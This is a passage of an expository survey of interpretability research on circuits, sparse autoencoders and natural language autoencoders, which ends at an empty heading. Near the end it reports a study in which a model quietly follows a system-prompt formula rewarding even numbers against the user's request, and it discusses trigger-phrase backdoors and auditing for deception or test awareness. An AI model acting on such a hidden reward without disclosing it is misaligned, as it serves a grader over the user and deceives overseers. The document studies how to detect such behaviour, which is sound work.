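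Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For each candidate, they searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if intervening on those neurons changed the network's output exactly as the matching intervention changed the algorithm's. Both passed, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways. Interventions of this kind distinguished the candidates in the two-pathway example, but here they left many possible explanations.

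As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Large language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but nobody has shown that they are.

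### Equally defensible analyses

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can measure how often reasonable analysts would reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the IOI task in *Explanation Multiplicity*, with a regulatory use in mind. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes their "general logic", and a circuit is one way to describe that logic.

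Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the faithfulness metric and the rule for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that named the layers mainly responsible (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these 7,561 picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

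An auditor who repeated a provider's analysis with other defensible settings would therefore usually reach a different statement. A provider could also try many settings and file the most convenient result. Mahale proposes that providers declare the full range of reasonable settings and file a statement only if a large majority of them produce it. The GPT-2 result falls far short of 80%, the lowest threshold in the study. Standardising one choice would not be enough, because 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the most influential choice, the faithfulness metric, was fixed.

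Much of the headline figure comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 27.1%. At a fixed size, random circuits disagreed more often than the discovered ones, so the search methods do find something real. Accuracy also varied with size, averaging between 51% and 95%, and a regulator could reasonably exclude the weakest circuits before comparing the rest. The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

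Even near-unanimous agreement among analysts would show only that a statement is reproducible. If every accepted method distorts a circuit's context in the same way, the analysts could all make the same mistake.

The method of comparison can also make circuits look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. For the ten top-scoring attention heads in each, the overlap was 0.666, where 0 means no heads in common and 1 means identical sets. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by their order in a list, which favoured the same positions in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell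 to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave 0.163, close to the random baseline of 0.155.

The low overlap shows that a claim of a shared circuit can depend on a sorting rule that few readers would think to ask about. It does not show that either model has several valid explanations, because the comparison was between two different models. Some broader findings were more stable. When Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the relative size of their circuits, repeated extractions gave the same order. They also removed the components that appeared in circuits for proofs with several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on proofs with several rules fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%.

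### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits may contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and the researchers changed only how rare the words were. They used five sets of words, four with different levels of rarity and one mixed, and searched for circuits three times on each set.

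In the largest model, most of the difference between the resulting circuits was noise from the search. Circuits for different sets had an average overlap of only 0.37, but circuits from repeated searches on the same set had an average overlap of just 0.39.

The researchers then took the connections that all five circuits shared and added those found for only one set of words. The added connections improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on the set they came from. If they had handled, say, rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In every model except the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

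The researchers ran a control experiment to check that the method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

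The circuits in the main experiment also shared a coarser description. Between 85% and 100% of the heads in the familiar two-step copying mechanism belonged to the shared core. An analyst would have had better support for reporting that mechanism than for reporting a list of connections.

Mahale considered whether the conflicting GPT-2 circuits might be interchangeable in the same way, in which case they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than chance given how often each was right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports agreement of 78% to 93% in the four larger models. But the circuits in those models were right on 88% to 96% of prompts, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree about 79% to 92% of the time. The case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the transfer tests. Someone investigating a failure would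 need evidence that different circuits make the same mistakes, and neither study provides it.

The Pythia experiments changed the words and mostly kept one search method, while Mahale changed the method. One method might find interchangeable versions of a mechanism while different methods still find circuits that behave differently.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Explanations may also conflict because each is incomplete, and further work can then reconcile them. This happened with small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the same set. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the result.

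*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and finds the rearrangement that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (December 2023) proposed instead that neurons in the same kind of network sort rearrangements into blocks called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. On this account, each neuron detects when the result lies outside a particular block, and the network then favours the answers outside it. The coset study also warned researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly.

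*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2025) found that both accounts were partly right. Individual neurons had the properties that each study described, but neither study explained how the neurons work together. According to the new account, the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for every pair of them. The first study had found that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another. The new account explains this because the common kind needs 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

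Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, then calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the right answer scores 5 points higher than any other answer in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

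They trained 100 networks on the 120 rearrangements. Using the coset account, they could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any network. They proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks using the new account, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half of the networks the new account gave no guarantee, and inspection showed that many of these worked differently from how it describes.

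Causal interventions had not exposed the gaps in the coset account. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that could not work that way, the results still seemed to support the account. The proofs have the opposite weakness. They assume the worst about everything an explanation leaves out, so a true but partial explanation, such as the coset account, can score 0%. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies whether training leads networks to such matrices for any finite group.

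### When multiplicity matters for a safety decision

When several explanations pass the same test, the choice between them matters if they would lead to different decisions. Suppose X in the two-pathway model is a trigger phrase and the output is a harmful action. A developer who only wants to know whether the phrase causes the action can use {A}, {B} or {A, B}, because all three give the same answer. A developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs {A, B}, because disabling only A, as the circuit {A} would suggest, leaves B to produce the action. Running the edited model on the trigger phrase would reveal the failure, but only if the developer knows the phrase.

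Explanations that agree on every tested input may lead to different predictions about a new situation, and the risk of accepting the wrong one is greater when nobody can run the test that would distinguish them. Claims that something is absent from a model are especially vulnerable to this problem, because finding a harmless circuit that accounts for the model's good behaviour does not rule out a second mechanism that behaves the same way in tests and differently elsewhere.

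Méloux and colleagues point out that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the model. This is a reasonable defence of a monitor or an edit whose effects developers can measure directly. It is less convincing for a regulatory filing about how a system reaches its decisions, because the regulator relies on the explanation itself.

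Behavioural benchmarks largely avoid the problem because they measure only performance. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, a model's average performance on a given set of tasks is identifiable, so a decision that depends only on that average can be made without knowing the mechanism. For a decision about situations outside the benchmark, the score alone does not show which mechanism produced it, though tests on the model's internals could have ruled some out.

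## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

Single neurons often mix several concepts, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features instead. An SAE splits an activation into parts. If those parts were the features the model computes with, researchers could list them, trace their effects and watch for dangerous ones.

### How the method works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. For an activation *x*, the SAE computes:

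*f = σ(Ex + b)*

*x̂ = Df + c*

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each remaining number by its own direction and adds these up to give *x̂*, a reconstruction of the activation. Each entry in *f* is called a latent. Many authors call latents "features", but it is an open question whether they match the features the model uses.

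Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise:

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. In the original design, the penalty is the sum of the numbers in *f*. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues expanded activations of 2,304 numbers from Google's Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparison.

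The training loss doesn't measure what the latents mean, so researchers label them afterwards, usually with a language model's help. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to identify that half. The latent's interpretability score is the share of passages classified correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

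The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, *x − x̂*, has no latent or label. Researchers usually report its size through explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. Ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reached 0.85, which leaves 15% unexplained.

This remainder can include concepts the SAE missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small. One with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but one with 768 had no similar latent. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. An explanation built from the smaller SAE's latents would therefore miss this concept.

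Averages can hide such gaps. The largest SAE in the study, with 98,304 latents, recovered 98% of the predictive performance the model loses when its activation is set to zero. Zeroing a whole activation greatly worsens the model's predictions, so this is a lenient comparison. The missing 2% could also include large errors on a few rare inputs.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The sparsity penalty can favour a dictionary that lacks the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and would need only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both active with strength 1, the first SAE's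 penalty is 2. The second SAE uses a single direction halfway between them with strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the SAE with the lower penalty has no latent for "blue", which the model uses in its computation.

Sparsity can also make latents unreliable through feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has a latent for "lion", the general latent may stay inactive on that word, so its label is wrong for words that other latents cover.

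*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Circuits have the same non-identifiability problem. The autoencoder's loss also takes no account of later layers, so a direction can explain much of the variance without affecting the output, and one that explains very little may decide the answer.

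### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested how serious these problems are by constructing artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE favourable settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

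In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing the rarer features is a serious limitation for safety work, where the concepts of interest may be rare in ordinary text.

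The features in the earlier test were independent, but real features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also tried a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, and the other designs matched the true features poorly despite reconstructing their inputs well. TopK did not have this advantage on a real language model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so on real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones:

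- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

Besides explained variance and interpretability, the comparison used two tests of individual concepts. Sparse probing finds the latent that best separates two groups of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can sort them using that latent alone. Causal editing replaces some latents at the word "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

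The best restricted SAEs came close to the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best restricted version for each test. No single version did equally well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
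|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Training improves the scores. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, across two models and three layers. The ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. But the gains on individual concepts were often small. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, an SAE with random directions achieved almost nine-tenths of the ordinary SAE's advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by luck.

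The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a restricted direction can still move far closer to a real feature than a random direction would typically be. The encoder can also learn, and the interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active. The soft-frozen version's score of 0.87 may therefore partly reflect real learning. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

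This objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. With the minimum similarity raised to 0.95, a direction can have a similarity of at most about 0.31 to a perpendicular feature. Yet the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method itself. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the restricted versions alongside it.

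### Autoencoders trained on random models

A more drastic control is to randomise the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a Llama model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions identified the words that activated each latent.

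In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, where each occurrence of a word entered the model as a new random vector. This suggests that the scores were similar because each word still enters a random network as the same vector every time. An SAE can therefore find a latent that responds to "lion", and a language model can label it correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

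Latents from trained models did respond to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those from random models remained tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models, but their result shows that a high average interpretability score is not by itself evidence of learned computation.

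### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Close scores could mean either that ordinary SAEs are little better than partly random ones or that the benchmarks don't measure the difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the second possibility for SAEBench, the standard set of tests.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.03 between ordinary and partly random SAEs, though they averaged three training runs rather than comparing single ones. For interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. Both thresholds account only for noise in the test, not for variation between SAEs trained from different seeds.

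Two other tests were worse, because when they removed 500 latents, an SAE's scores fell as training went on. That would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One of the tests removes latents associated with a misleading attribute, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. The other removes latents associated with one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes are unaffected. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using either test to judge SAEs.

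The remaining tests distinguish very different SAEs better than similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable test was an expanded version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

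Noisy benchmarks cannot establish that partly random SAEs are as good as ordinary ones, and they provide little support for claims that a new design finds truer features.

### Do different autoencoders find the same features?

Comparing the dictionaries directly provides evidence that does not depend on these benchmarks. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, one that is unique and complete and whose units cannot be divided further.

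Researchers tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by adding latents from larger ones. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768, and adding latents of this kind generally improved the reconstruction. Larger SAEs therefore contain new information as well as more finely divided versions of what smaller ones already capture.

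To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The model could also still have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those of related concepts. A better-supported conclusion is that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

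Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs learn the same features each time by training them on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

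Some of the latents found in only one run were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a description score of 0.865, but its closest match in another run was unrelated. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another would find.

How much SAEs from different training runs agree depends on their design. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents in common between runs. But consistency alone does not show that latents are features of the model, since every run could learn one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

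Disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds can make them seem less reliable than they are. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 study, which found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of directions that recur between runs. Two SAEs may therefore describe the same plane with different axes. Researchers could rely on the plane, but a label for a single axis would still depend on the seed.

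More training data makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For the original design, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data than the latents needed to become reproducible.

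These figures measure agreement with one longer run, not between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting values. If they did, independent runs might agree less. Their mathematical analysis also shows why data alone may not be enough. SAEs trained on different amounts of data are guaranteed to converge on the same dictionary only if the loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it. The blue square example shows that even this dictionary could be wrong.

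### Practical tests against simpler methods

An SAE could still be useful if its latents made some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes on 113 classification datasets, for tasks such as identifying front-page headlines. An SAE calculates its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can help a probe only by making information already in the activations easier to use.

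To imitate the choice a practitioner would face, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to select the best of five ordinary kinds of probe for each dataset, then repeated the selection with probes on SAE latents added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly.

SAE probes did no better on average than standard probes when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example when a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English was tested in another language. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under these difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns.

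Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in March 2025, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite the report as evidence that other approaches often outperform SAEs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the report and the study of 113 datasets, so the two results are not fully independent. But several members of the team had helped build Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, and had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

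Kantamneni and colleagues mention some studies with positive results. In these, SAE latents helped to remove bias from a classifier, and ablating latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single case, and the quality of the comparisons varied.

### Attempted repairs

Most repairs change how the SAE selects its active latents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, traced one fault of TopK to this step. A useful latent should stay active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. For latents active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, the chance of staying active fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points as *k* rose from 32 to 128. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. Reconstruction error also fell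 as *k* rose, so a developer who looked only at that error would have chosen the less reliable setting.

A slight change of wording can change which latents make the cutoff when their scores are close, such as 1.02 for the weakest selected latent and 1.01 for the strongest rejected one. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps the original latents ranked above these close competitors. This raised the chance that rare latents stay active by 8.83 percentage points on new text, with little change in reconstruction. A latent that stays active when text is reworded is more useful as a label, but it may still not be a feature the model uses.

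Other researchers have changed what the autoencoder reconstructs. Transcoders, for example, predict an MLP's output from its input, so they approximate a step of the computation instead of a single activation. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that their results apply to them.

### Which uses survive

Defenders of SAEs argue that critics have been testing them on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues state this view in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). An SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest patterns that nobody had thought to test, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of something researchers already know to look for.

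SAEs can help researchers form useful hypotheses even if the latents are not the model's own features. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find narrow kinds of text on which one language model performs better than another. Researchers can check each hypothesis by collecting more text of that kind and comparing the models on it. If the latent arose only because of the random seed, the difference will not appear in the new text. Variation between seeds can help, because different runs may produce different hypotheses to test.

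This defence is convincing when researchers independently check what an SAE finds, but SAEs should also be compared with simpler discovery tools. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs could expose mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, but they then obtained similar results without SAEs.

The defence does not cover claims that a model lacks some feature. Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for latents related to deception and finds none. The model may still represent deception in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, or in a direction that an SAE trained with another seed or a larger dictionary would have found. SAEs also missed rare features most often in the synthetic tests, so the empty search would be weak evidence that the model is honest.

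## Are descriptions of activations in plain language faithful?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder need labels before anyone can read them. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic uses NLAs in audits of its models before release. The descriptions are often plausible, but training rewards how well another model can rebuild the activation from them, not whether they are true.

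### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study, the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats these steps:

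1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt for the verbaliser, in the place where a token's vector would normally go.
3. The verbaliser writes a description. It receives only the activation and the fixed prompt, not the passage.
4. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs a vector.
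5. The squared distance between this vector and the original activation is the error, which the training program uses to adjust both copies.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to match the original activation. The verbaliser samples its words, and the reconstruction error can't pass back through that sampling. The verbaliser is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error.

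Researchers measure the reconstruction by explained variance, as they do for sparse autoencoders. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This alone brings explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting style. An NLA therefore learns how to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses, and later training corrects those guesses only where that improves reconstruction.

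### Tools that answer questions about activations

Several earlier tools also turn activations into text. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation into a prompt and let an ordinary language model continue it. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples whose answers researchers already know. Activation oracles use the same approach with more general training.

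With these trained tools, an auditor can ask directly whether a model recognises that it is being tested. But the tool can guess a plausible answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering version and asked it about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA has no question to guess from. It also needs no labelled answers, so its descriptions can include something that nobody thought to ask about.

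High scores on question-answering tests can also be misleading. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes and LatentQA on questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA and the baseline both averaged 64% across six tasks, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The benchmark therefore could not show that either tool had found anything beyond the input.

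Li and colleagues then tested cases where the model writing the answers knew facts that the target model did not. The answering model often used its own knowledge. The verbaliser in an NLA is also a full language model, so it could make the same mistake. If a description mentions Austin, the target model may have worked out the capital of Texas, or the verbaliser may have added it from its own knowledge.

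### Why a good reconstruction does not make the text true

A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a description with two parts. The first part identifies the activation by stating that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second explains its role by stating that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

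Suppose the reconstruction error is 3.0 with the first part alone, and adding the second part leaves it unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false one, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might also leave it at 3.0. All three descriptions would then have the same score, although one is incomplete and another is false. In practice, extra words will usually move the reconstructed vector a little, but they improve the score only if they move it closer to the original, which a false statement can do as well as a true one.

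An intervention could distinguish between these descriptions. If the activation makes the model soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter. Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

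Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests with NLAs. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at that point suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

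In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not contain the answer, so this result is better evidence that the activation influences the choice than the rhyme was. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

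Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but not that the activation must be a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions could respond to the same edit in the same way. An auditor who only wants to know whether the formula influenced the answer may not need to know which it is. The distinction matters more if the auditor wants to claim that the model is trying to please a grader.

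### Testing one claim at a time

A description can contain a dozen claims but has only one reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore deleted claims about the input text one by one. On average, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

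Broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposes judging each claim separately by changing it to a false alternative:

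*grounding of a claim = score of the description − score with that claim changed*

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If changing the date of an event in a description lowers its score only from 0.840 to 0.835, the reconstruction hardly depends on the date.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases, and by more than 0.02 in only 4.2%. These percentages are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic, which suggests that many of the details were missing from the activation.

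A claim that passes this test may still be false. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words helped the reconstruction. For example, a verbaliser might always write "red" for blue objects while the reconstructor learns to turn "red" into the vector for blue. Changing "red" to another colour would then damage the reconstruction, even though "red" was wrong.

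Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced explained variance. But a code like the one for blue objects could survive both changes, because the new text would still call the objects red.

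To remedy this, Dingeto proposes training the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen information from its activations. This removed the codes in the artificial setting, but on a small pretrained model only 44% to 46% of the verbaliser's statements about the chosen information were true. Developers must also decide in advance what they will want to read, so the method is less useful for finding unexpected problems.

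### Is the verbaliser rewriting the input?

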